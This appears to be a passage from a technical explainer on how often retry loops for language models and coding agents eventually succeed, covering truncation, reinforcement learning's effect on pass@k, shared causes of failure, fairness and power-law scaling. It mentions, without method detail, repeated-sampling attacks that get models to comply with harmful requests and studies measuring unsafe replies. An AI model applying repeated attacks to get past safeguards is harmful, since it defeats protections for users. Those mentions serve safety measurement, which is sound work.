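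A correct answer doesn't have to match what a particular person wrote. A patch can still work with a different variable name or with two lines in another order. The success probability is zero only if the truncation rule removes at least one token from every correct text. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that this is uncommon in school and competition mathematics. They sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter model using top-p at 0.95, and within 8,192 attempts per problem it gave an accepted answer to 99.6 percent of a standard set of 500 problems.

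A low exclusion rate doesn't guarantee that a retry can succeed either. If the task allows only one answer, as in the operator example, excluding any part of that answer makes success impossible.

### Whether training removes solutions

After a model learns to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the token choices in successful attempts more probable. Since probabilities add up to 1, other outputs become less probable, and some of these may be the model's only way to solve a different problem.

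Researchers look for such losses using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Yue and colleagues compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher when k was 1, but with tens or hundreds of samples the original "base" models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

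Lucky guesses can inflate such results. Someone guessing at random on an AIME problem has a 23 percent chance of being right at least once in 256 tries, and would almost certainly be right at least once in 8,192. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On AIME 2024, the base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where guesses rarely pass the tests.

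Wu and colleagues compared the results problem by problem, mostly with 1,024 to 8,192 samples. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Every other model they tested also lost more problems than it gained, although the numbers were small for the two with 14 billion parameters (8 gained and 23 lost for one, 16 gained and 23 lost for the other). An earlier version of ProRL solved 28 percent of the leg_counting puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 4 percent for the base model. After 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved 40 percent and ProRL 30 percent.

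The aim of the training does not require these losses. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal update, which only shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones, multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. That factor is at least 1, so no solution becomes harder to find. Real training uses a limited number of samples to adjust parameters that all problems share, so it can make a solution rarer even if that solution was never marked wrong.

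Several later papers dispute that reinforcement learning is limited to what the base model could already do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 problems from one family of puzzles, and the model solved none of them in 128 samples each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write program specifications, then compared it with the version before that training. Within 256 samples, 33 problems were solved only after the training and one only before it. The earlier version had already been trained for the task in other ways, so it was not a base model of the kind that Yue and colleagues tested.

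*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps reconcile the two sides. It tracked the problems that a model could not solve in 256 samples and found that ordinary reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve some of them. As training went on, the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, which hid the gain in the overall score.

Problems with no successful sample are hard to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues added a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model in training could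 solve. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found.

Zhang and colleagues compared a base model with its trained version on 120 AIME problems. With one sample per problem, the trained model solved 19.8 percent and the base model 10.3 percent, but with 256 samples the two were level at 61.4 and 61.6 percent. The researchers then combined the models by generating text with the base model but using the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4 percent of positions. This combination solved 67.5 percent in 256 samples. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of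 significance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole attempt gave no such benefit, although in principle that mixture can produce everything that either model can.

For a retry loop, these results are evidence that the probability of success can be small, but none of them shows that it is zero. Training leaves softmax probabilities positive, so it cannot reduce a text's probability to zero. It can, however, push a needed token below the cutoff of a truncation rule. Yue, Wu and Zhang and their colleagues all sampled with top-p at 0.95, so their counts cannot show whether truncation had removed a solution or the solution had only become rare. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k with a limited number of samples does not identify everything a model can generate.

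### What a run of failures can show

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent attempts all fail, to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is slightly less than 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n failures in a row, a developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n. Wu and colleagues give the example of 8,192 failures, which put p below about 0.00037. For the patch, 100 failures put p below 0.03, so they do not even rule out the true value of 0.02.

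The puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* allow a tighter limit on the average success probability. With 100 problems and 128 samples each, the untrained model failed at least 12,800 times, so the average was probably below 0.023 percent. It could be zero, but it could also be one success in 5,000 attempts. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a base model solved none of a set of dice problems with four attempts at each, 46 percent with 512, and all of them with 8,192.

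The limit 3/n never reaches zero, so no number of failures proves that p is zero. To show that success is impossible, a developer has to find the cause, such as a length limit that is too short or a truncation rule that removes a token every solution needs.

Showing that p is above zero is easier with one correct output, perhaps written by a person. The developer can run the model over that text and check whether the sampling rule keeps each token in turn. If it keeps them all, p is at least the product of their probabilities, which is above zero. If it cuts any of them, the model can't produce this text under that rule, but it may still be able to produce another correct one. Turning off truncation would make this text possible too, but would lead to more nonsense in the other attempts.

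## Whether the chance of success holds up across attempts

A single correct output proves that the model can succeed from the state that produced it, but not that it can still succeed after fifty failures, which may have left misleading notes in the prompt or damaged files on the disk. Van Glabbeek objected that the chance of success might shrink too fast for eventual success to be certain. There is an exact limit to how fast it can shrink before that happens.

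### How much the chance can shrink

Write cₙ for the probability that attempt n passes, given that all earlier attempts failed. The first n attempts then all fail with probability

(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

This holds even if the attempts are not independent, because each factor already takes the earlier failures into account.

If every attempt passes with probability at least some fixed ε > 0, whatever happened before, then the probability that the first n attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound approaches zero as n grows, so a loop that keeps retrying almost surely succeeds, as it did against the adversary who switches between two prompts.

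A floor is enough, but it is more than the argument needs. The loop almost surely succeeds exactly when some cₙ equals 1 or

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + … = ∞

An infinite sum is enough because 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ. The probability that the first n attempts all fail is therefore at most exp(−(c₁ + … + cₙ)), which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. If instead the sum is finite and no cₙ equals 1, then from some attempt on, the remaining terms add up to less than one half. A loop that reaches that attempt has less than a one-half chance of ever passing. The probability of reaching it is above zero, so the probability of endless failure is too.

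This is a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results on whether infinitely many events in a sequence occur. The textbook version adds up the unconditional probabilities of the events. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then infinitely many of them occur. Conditioning each probability on the earlier failures removes the need for independence.

Two sequences show where the boundary lies. If attempt n passes with probability 1/(n + 1)², the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The product simplifies, and the first n attempts all fail with probability

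(n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

This is 50.5 percent after 100 attempts and never drops below 50 percent, so half of all such loops run forever.

If attempt n passes with probability 1/(n + 1), the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the first n attempts all fail with probability 1/(n + 1). That is about 1 percent after 100 attempts and tends to zero, so the loop almost surely succeeds although its chances have no floor. The average number of attempts is the sum of these failure probabilities over n = 0, 1, 2, …, which is

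1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

Half of these loops pass on the first attempt, but the rare long waits are so long that the average is infinite.

Past attempts cannot show whether the chances of success across all attempts add up to infinity, because that depends only on future attempts. A developer who wants to rely on eventual success therefore needs a reason to expect the chance to remain high enough, such as that every attempt starts from the same prompt and restored files.

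### Whether a text ends

The same condition determines whether a language model ever finishes a single reply. Without a length limit, sampling might never draw the end token. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call a model tight if its texts end with probability one. A model is tight exactly when the end token's probability at each step, given that the text has not already ended, reaches 1 at some step or adds up to infinity over all steps.

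Du and colleagues build two small networks that differ only in how fast the probability of the end token falls. In the first, that probability is 1/(eᵗ + 1) after t tokens, which is always above zero, but the text ends only about 70 percent of the time. In the second, it is 1/(t + 1) at step t, as in the loop with the infinite average wait, and the text ends with probability 1.

Most current language models are transformers, and Du and colleagues prove that text generated by a transformer ends with probability one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the numbers it computes stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets. The token scores are therefore bounded too, so the softmax keeps the end token's probability above a fixed positive minimum at every step.

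The same reasoning gives every token a floor, not just the end token, so a correct patch of 200 tokens also has a floor, whatever transcript precedes it. In theory, even an agent with an endlessly growing transcript would almost surely write the patch at some point. But if the floor for one token were one in ten billion, the floor for the patch would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Truncation removes the guarantee, because it can set the probability of a needed token to zero after some transcripts. Earlier attempts may also have changed the files so that the patch is no longer correct.

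### Transcripts that keep growing

Katoen's fairness theorem cannot replace such an argument because it covers only states that recur. If an agent keeps its whole transcript, no state recurs, so the theorem implies nothing about whether the agent succeeds.

One reply is that no real transcript grows forever, because the program has to drop or summarise the older parts once the model's context window is full. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible full contexts, which is still a finite number. If the context is the whole state and nothing else affects the draws, the agent is a finite Markov chain. Katoen's criterion then applies, so the agent almost surely succeeds as long as success is always reachable.

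Such a chain even has a lower bound on its chance of success over enough steps. Each state has a shortest path to success. If the longest of these paths has N steps and the least probable has probability q, every stretch of N steps reaches success with probability at least q. With so many states, N could be far too large and q far too small for the bound to matter in practice.

Success may also become unreachable. Du and colleagues describe a model that looks only at the last token. At the start and after an "a", the next token is "a" with probability 0.7, "b" with probability 0.2 and the end token with probability 0.1. After a "b", the next token is always "b". So the text ends with probability one third and otherwise continues with "b" forever. They prove that Katoen's criterion, with the end of the text as the goal, decides whether the text from any finite-state model almost surely ends.

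Truncation can create the same kind of dead end for an agent. Suppose the agent summarises its work whenever its context window fills up, and a wrong diagnosis of the bug gets into the summary. If truncation then removes every token that would depart from this diagnosis, each new summary repeats it and the agent never tries anything else. Without truncation, the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the agent can still abandon the diagnosis, though this may be very unlikely.

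The context is also rarely the whole state. A coding agent changes files, databases and remote services, and these changes remain when the program clears old text from the context window. If the agent's notes on disk can grow without limit, the chain again has infinitely many states. If an attempt deletes something that every solution needs, the agent has reached a dead end, and changing its context won't help.

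### Causes that all attempts share

The chance of success can also be zero from the start without anyone knowing. Suppose a planning program reads the bug report once and writes the prompt for all attempts at the patch. There is a 10 percent chance that it misreads the report, in which case no attempt can pass. Otherwise, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of passing. Even with unlimited retries, the loop has only a 90 percent chance of success.

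The developer sees only the failures. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program misread the report, given n failures in a row, is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98ⁿ)

| Failures so far | Probability of a misreading | Chance that the next attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 46% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.27% |

The true chance of success stays fixed throughout the loop, at either 0.02 or zero. But each failure raises the probability that the misreading occurred, so cₙ shrinks, fast enough that its sum is finite.

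The example also shows why the plain probabilities are not enough to guarantee eventual success. Before the loop starts, every attempt has a 1.8 percent chance of passing, so the sum of these chances over infinitely many attempts is infinite. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 passes would be 97 percent, but it is actually 88 percent.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule. Let p be the chance that an attempt passes, given a hidden state that all the attempts share. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the probability that at least one passes is never higher than it would be for fully independent attempts with the same average p. With two or more attempts, the two probabilities are equal only if the hidden state doesn't affect p. This is because the chance of k failures, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so its average is at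 least as high as its value at the average p. Shared causes also raise the probability that all k attempts pass above what independence predicts, and the paper recommends checking for this excess as a warning sign.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. In the example, after 2,000 failures we could be almost certain of a misreading, but we would have learned nothing about how a better prompt would perform.

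*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents a program that fits Markov chains to agent logs and checks whether the fit is good enough to use. One check compares the predicted and observed times to success. Another tests whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. The researchers tried both checks on 15 sets of artificial logs in which each step depended on the two before it. The check on success times rejected none of the sets, while the check on earlier states rejected all of them. A process with memory can therefore produce success times that look memoryless.

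The program also passed its checks on seven collections of logs that imitated well-known agent designs. It fitted a chain to half of each collection, and its predictions for the other half were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. But a Markov chain had generated these logs too, so the result shows only that the program can recover a Markov chain from noisy logs. It doesn't show that real agents behave like one, so it doesn't support the assumption of Dantas and colleagues that the chance of success stays constant at each stage.

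### Eight attempts at the same work

Data from real agents show how much the odds of success differ from task to task. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 programming requests. An agent works through a chain in order. It starts a new conversation for each request but continues from the files it left behind. Hidden tests check the result, and the agent never learns the outcome. Ten models each made eight separate attempts at every chain, starting from the original files each time.

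On average, 51 percent of attempts completed their chain, and the average model completed 71 percent of the chains at least once in eight attempts. If every chain had the same 51 percent chance on each attempt, the second figure would be 99.7 percent (1 − 0.49⁸). Retrying adds little because some chains are easy and others are close to impossible.

The average success rate is therefore not enough to predict how much retries will help. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash had similar averages, 53 and 51 percent, but with eight attempts GPT-6 Astra completed 64 percent of the chains and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 78 percent.

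On 19 of the chains, every model failed all eight of its attempts, for a total of 80 failures per chain. Success may still have been possible, because if each attempt at a chain had a 1 percent chance of success, there would be a 45 percent chance that all 80 failed.

The models also tended to fail in the same places. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 44 of the chains and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, each at its own rate, the expected numbers would have been 0.2 and 0.3. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed at the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with an expected 5 percent if the positions were unrelated. After one model fails, switching to another is therefore less likely to succeed than the second model's average score suggests.

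Some of the shared causes are in the tests. A judge model re-examined 1,733 doubtful failures and attributed 795 of them to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No person checked these labels, so they are only indicative. Another model or attempt had passed nearly all of the 1,733 requests from a correct starting point, so the requests were rarely impossible.

The wording of the request can also cause repeated failures. In one project, an agent had to make three decorators work together on the same function. Decorators are labels that change what a function does. An earlier request had specified how two of them should behave when used alone, but the new request didn't mention this. GPT-5.6 decided that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and its changes broke that behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the same two tests in all eight of its attempts,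 while Claude Opus 5.5 never failed them. The model interpreted the request afresh in each attempt, but the wording made the same mistake likely every time. Eight failures alone are still compatible with a success probability of up to 31 percent.

### Attempts that start from earlier mistakes

Files persist within a chain, so the same experiment also shows how uncorrected mistakes affect later work. As long as an agent had made no mistakes, its chance of handling the next request correctly stayed fairly steady. Cuadron and Gupta used each model's average rate of first failures per request to predict the share of chains it would complete without a mistake. The predictions, which assumed that this rate was constant, were only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points too high.

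The chance of success fell as mistakes accumulated. In one set of runs, Kimi K3 failed 12 percent of requests when no earlier defect remained in the code, 18 percent with one defect, 39 percent with two and 90 percent with five or more. These figures overstate the effect of the defects, because requests made when the code had many defects came late in chains that were already going badly.

In a fairer comparison, three models attempted the request that followed a mistake, starting either from their own broken code or from the developers' correct code. They failed 22 to 29 percent of the time on the broken code and 6 to 14 percent on the correct code. The difference was 19 percentage points for Kimi K3, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 9 for Claude Fable 5, though the last was not statistically significant.

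A further experiment comes closer to a retry loop. After a mistake, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try to repair its work, up to eight times in the same conversation and on the same files. Dividing the repairs in each round by the mistakes still open at its start gives an estimate of cₙ:

| Repair round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
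| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 12% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 31% | 16% | 10% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

After eight rounds, more than 40 percent of the mistakes remained. The decline has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have repaired the easy mistakes early, leaving those that had a low chance of repair from the start, like the misread bug report. Or a conversation full of failed repairs may have made the next repair worse. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some runs also hit a time limit and counted as failures, which lowers the later figures. Eight rounds are too few to show whether the chance levels off at 2 or 3 percent or keeps falling.

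When the message named the failing tests, both models repaired about 46 percent of the mistakes in one round, but with the bare message they needed about three rounds to repair as many.

### Retries that are not new draws

Even with a fixed prompt and restored files, a retry helps only if it produces a new draw. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. If every attempt uses the same seed and the model computes the same scores, every attempt repeats the first. The loop for the patch then has a 2 percent chance of ever passing, no matter how many times it retries. Rotating among ten seeds raises that chance to only 18 percent.

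Using a new seed for each attempt solves the problem in practice, though not quite in theory. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a loop that sets one for each attempt must eventually reuse a seed. That makes no difference if p is 0.02, but if p is one in a trillion, the chance that at least one of the seeds leads to a correct output is only about 0.4 percent.

Stored replies have the same effect as a repeated seed. Some programs save the answer to a prompt and return it when the same prompt arrives again, so a retry draws no new sample. A developer can check for this by counting duplicates. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each prompt 100 times at each temperature to measure how often models gave unsafe replies. Before calculating the rates, Broadwater confirmed that every combination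 of prompt and temperature had yielded 100 separate samples with no sign of duplication, and then assumed that the samples were independent. Counting duplicates cannot detect a shared cause such as a misleading prompt, which can make 100 different replies fail for the same reason.

Even at temperature zero, supposedly identical attempts can differ. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, cite earlier studies in which hosted models gave varying replies under settings meant to prevent this. One cause is that servers process requests from several users together, in groups that change. The grouping can change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding errors, and a tiny error can determine which of two nearly tied tokens scores highest.

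A retry at temperature zero may therefore succeed after a failure, but this variation is a poor basis for a fairness assumption. It depends partly on what other users send, so the sampling software does not define its probabilities, and nobody can derive a minimum chance of success. If the model gives a wrong token a much higher probability than any other, rounding errors will not change the result.

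The provider may also replace the model while the loop is running. Zhao argues that changes to a service can make earlier evidence less relevant and that claims about reliability should include the version they cover. An update can also help by removing a weakness that made every earlier attempt fail. For a loop without a time limit, a minimum chance of success would have to hold for every future version, which no one can test today.

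### What a fresh start repairs

A fresh start makes attempts identical only in the things that it resets.

| What the loop resets | Problems this removes | Problems that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The context | Misleading notes and failed attempts in the transcript | Damaged files, a misread task |
| The context and the files | Damage to the files as well | A misread task, changes to outside services |
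| The context, the files and the plan | A one-off misreading as well | Missing information, changes to outside services |

Clearing the context alone did not help in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments. They took broken code from three models and continued working on it in a new conversation without mentioning the mistake. Compared with continuing the old conversation, the failure rate on the next request hardly changed for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 and rose by 4 percentage points for Claude Fable 5. Repairing the code did restore the chance of success. Kimi K3 failed 3 percent of the next requests after a successful repair and 25 percent after an unsuccessful one, although the mistakes it managed to repair may have been less serious.

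For the misread bug report, the restart has to include the planning program. Suppose the program's misreadings are independent across runs. The loop succeeds with probability 90 percent if it uses one plan for all 300 attempts, and 99 percent if it gets a new plan after every 100. With regular replanning, the probability approaches 100 percent as the loop continues. If the bug report leaves out something essential, every plan will be wrong, and someone has to supply the missing information.

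A fresh start also discards anything useful that the agent has learned, so a developer may not want one before every attempt. A compromise is to let the agent keep its notes and files for nine attempts and reset everything before the tenth. If each fresh attempt at the patch passes with probability 0.02, the probability that every attempt fails over k of these ten-attempt cycles is at most 0.98ᵏ, however badly the notes affect the other attempts. The success probabilities then sum to infinity as the loop continues, provided that the nine attempts between resets cannot damage anything that the reset fails to restore.

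## How long success takes

A guarantee of success with probability one doesn't limit how long success takes, so engineers who take the practical view would replace "the loop eventually passes" with a statement such as "the loop passes within 150 attempts with probability 95 percent". Anyone can test this statement by running the loop many times and counting how often it takes more than 150 attempts. But setting such a limit requires a lower bound on p, the probability that one attempt passes, while the guarantee of eventual success requires only that p is above zero.

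### Typical and unlucky waits

If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the mean number of attempts is 1/p, as for a single stage of the 4/δ model. For the patch, the mean is 50. Half of all such loops finish within 35 attempts, but some take far longer. To pass with probability 95 percent, the loop needs enough attempts to bring (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that they all fail, down to 0.05, so

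n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This gives 149 attempts for the patch. Cutting the risk of failure from 5 percent to 0.5 percent takes only another 114. A small p adds many more attempts, since dividing p by ten multiplies every wait by about ten.

If p is one in a million and an attempt takes one minute, the mean wait is 1.9 years, and reaching a 95 percent chance of success takes 5.7 years. Past failures do not shorten the wait, so a loop that has failed for five years still has 1.9 years to go on average. Running 1,000 attempts at a time would reduce the mean to about 17 hours, but the loop would still need a million attempts on average, each of which costs money.

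### Repeated sampling and the power law

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much retries helped models that are now long out of date. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem and recorded pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k samples. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent with one sample and 7.1 percent with 10,000. An agent given reported bugs in real software fixed 15.9 percent with one run and 56 percent with 250. Eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

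They also found that a simple formula often fits the results:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a / kᵇ

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the problems. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. That share therefore falls as a power of k, which is much slower than the exponential fall of (1 − p)ᵏ.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. It uses Pythia's results on 128 mathematics problems and the results of repeated attacks on other models, where success means getting a model to comply with one of 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially as attempts increased. The power law appeared only in the average, because a small fraction of the problems and requests had an extremely low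 chance of success per attempt. After many attempts, these make up nearly all of the ones that have not yet succeeded.

Suppose that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all problems is then exactly

1 / (k + 1)

so 1 percent of the problems remain unsolved after 99 attempts at each. Another 99 attempts at each of these solve only about half of them. If all problems had the same p and 1 percent remained after 99 attempts, another 99 would leave only 0.01 percent.

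The theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues covers other distributions. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities over the problems. If, for p near zero,

f(p) ≈ C pᵇ⁻¹

for some positive C and b, then for large k

−ln(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) / kᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if pass@k follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have this form.

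If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts almost certainly solve any problem whose p is much larger than 1/k. For large k, the unsolved share therefore depends only on the density of p near zero, which is taken here to be C pᵇ⁻¹. For small p, the probability that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, and integrating e⁻ᵏᵖ C pᵇ⁻¹ over p gives an unsolved share of about C Γ(b) / kᵇ. A smaller b means that a larger share of the problems is nearly impossible. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts per problem, which is 2 times as many for b = 1 and 1,024 times as many for b = 0.1.

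The theorem also explains why attacks on the model Llama 3 8B were an exception, succeeding faster than any power law predicts. The attacks worked on every request within the budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the average.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the power law is common because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results that show a striking pattern. Neither reason implies that a particular company's tasks follow the same law.

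### When the mean wait is infinite

Suppose that a developer picks a problem at random and retries until the model solves it. The loop makes attempt k + 1 only if the first k attempts fail, so the mean number of attempts is the sum of these failure probabilities, averaged over the problems:

(1 − pass@0) + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + …

Under the power law, the terms eventually shrink like 1/kᵇ, so their sum, which is the mean wait, is infinite if b is at most 1. This is true even though p is above zero for the chosen problem and the model almost surely solves it.

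When p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the same as for the loop whose attempt n passes with probability 1/(n + 1). Here the problem stays the same between attempts, but each failure makes it more likely that the task was hard from the start, as with the misread bug report.

In practice, the exponent b is often below 1. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) estimated b at 0.34 for a small Llama model on 164 programming problems and at 0.12 for Brown and colleagues' bug-fixing agent. To halve the share of problems left unsolved, the Llama model would need about 8 times as many attempts per problem and the agent more than 300 times as many.

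If every p is above zero, the mean of 1/p can be infinite only when the supply of problems is unlimited and the power law continues to values of p far smaller than anyone has measured. For any finite set of problems the mean is finite, though the hardest few may account for almost all of it. In practice, a developer would find that the average wait keeps growing as the loop takes on more problems, because eventually a new problem takes longer than all the earlier ones combined.

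Researchers who study programs with random choices have names for these distinctions. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, define three properties:

- A program terminates almost surely if it stops with probability one under every scheduler.
- It terminates positively almost surely if its mean running time is also finite under every scheduler.
- Its termination is bounded if a single finite limit on the mean running time holds for all schedulers.

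The standard example of a program that has only the first property is the random walk that goes up or down with equal probability until it reaches 0. Let m be the mean number of steps from 1 to 0. Half the time, the first step reaches 0. Otherwise the walk is at 2 and has to descend two levels, which takes 2m steps on average. Therefore

m = 1 + ½ × 2m = 1 + m

and no finite m satisfies this equation.

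The second and third properties differ because of the scheduler's choices. Suppose a user can enlarge a job any number of times before it starts. Each enlargement quadruples the work but has a one in two chance of cancelling the job. If the user plans n enlargements, the job survives with probability 1/2ⁿ and then takes 4ⁿ units of work, so the mean is 2ⁿ. The mean is finite for every n, but it has no upper bound across all n. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana use a game with the same feature to show that proving a finite mean can require stronger methods than proving the other two properties.

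None of this affects a retry loop with a fixed prompt, which takes 1/p attempts on average. More generally, a finite Markov chain that almost surely reaches its goal has a finite mean wait. If every stretch of N steps reaches the goal with probability at least q, the mean wait is at most N/q steps.

### Spreading attempts over many problems

A developer with many problems and a limited budget can start on the next problem before solving the current one. Reset and Discard, a method from Meir and colleagues, attempts each problem once, removes the solved ones, and then goes through the rest again.

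Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 on half of the problems and 0.0001 on the other half. Retrying each problem until it is solved takes an average of 2 attempts for an easy problem and 10,000 for a hard one, or 5,001 per solved problem. If the supply of problems is unlimited, the developer can instead try each one once and move on. About a quarter of the attempts succeed, so each solved problem takes about 4 attempts on average.

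Solving problems one at a time takes, on average, as many attempts per solved problem as the average of 1/p, which can be infinite. Reset and Discard, which moves on after every attempt, takes 1 divided by the average p, which is always finite if the problems are solvable. When b is below 1, solving problems one at a time gives diminishing returns, because the number solved grows only like the number of attempts to the power b. With Reset and Discard and an unlimited supply of problems, the number solved grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every attempt is the best way to allocate independent attempts when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard.

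They tested this on the stored runs of the bug-fixing agent by replaying the results in random order, using 266 bugs with 250 runs each:

| Share of bugs fixed | Attempts, one bug at a time | Attempts, Reset and Discard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 |
| 15% | 9,576 | 293 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 |

The advantage shrinks as the method runs out of easy bugs. Reset and Discard changes only the order of the attempts, so a problem with p = 0.0001 still needs 10,000 attempts on average. The method doesn't help someone who has to solve one particular problem, such as the patch.

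### Why a deadline needs bounded fairness

Unlike ordinary fairness, Reset and Discard also limits how long each problem waits for its next turn. With 266 problems, it makes at most 265 other attempts before returning to one that is still unsolved.

The adversary who chooses the prompt for each attempt, and has to use the plain prompt infinitely often, can still delay success past any deadline. For a deadline of n attempts, the adversary can send the prompt that leaves room for only ten tokens n times, and the plain prompt from then on. This schedule is fair and almost surely succeeds, but the probability of success within n attempts is zero. Ordinary fairness therefore doesn't guarantee a positive probability of success by any fixed deadline.

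In *Bounded Fairness for Probabilistic Distributed Algorithms*, Crouzen, Hahn and colleagues describe a worse case, where a fair scheduler prevents success. Several computers work out their distances to a central one by repeatedly reading their neighbours' figures, and each update has a small chance of a fault that replaces the result with an arbitrary number. Whenever a computer has the right distance, the scheduler keeps giving it turns until a fault makes it wrong. The other computers' wait almost surely ends each time, so every computer gets infinitely many turns, but the network never has all its distances right.

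Their remedy is bounded fairness, which sets a lower limit L and an upper limit U on the number of steps between consecutive turns of the same process. With N processes, L is at most N and U is at least N. Every process must also get its first turn within U steps. If both limits equal N, the processes take turns in a fixed order.

For the adversary with three prompts, a limit of U = 10 means that any 10 attempts in a row include at least one with the plain prompt, so the probability that 10 × k attempts all fail is at most 0.98ᵏ. A 95 percent chance of success therefore takes at most 1,490 attempts. Unlike the termination proofs of Lengál and colleagues, this calculation needs the value of the limit.

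Crouzen and colleagues calculated how much the order of turns matters in a network of five computers that elect a leader while faults keep occurring. The table shows the long-run share of time in which the network has a single leader:

| Rule for taking turns | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded fairness, L = 3 and U = 7 | 13% | 89% |
| Bounded fairness, L = 4 and U = 6 | 34% | 85% |
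| Fixed order | 76% | 78% |
| Random order | 76% | 76% |

Simulating only random order would give 76 percent, although a mildly uneven order could reduce this to 13 percent. A random scheduler is therefore a poor substitute for one whose behaviour is unknown. The main drawback of bounded fairness is that it makes the model larger, because the check has to track how long ago each process last had a turn. This can multiply the number of states by U to the power N + 1, or 10,000 for three prompts and U = 10.

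### Calculating bounds for a language model

Even when the scheduler is controlled, a deadline for success still depends on the success probability p. Recent tools can calculate such probabilities from a model's token distributions, but only for short outputs.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a Markov chain whose states are the texts a model may write after a given opening. At each step, their tool keeps only the tokens that both top-p and top-k would keep, and all other tokens lead to a single end state. A standard program for checking Markov chains calculates the probability of an outcome such as copying a protected text. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33 percent probability of closely following the original for the next five tokens, compared with 6 percent for the smaller Gemma-2B.

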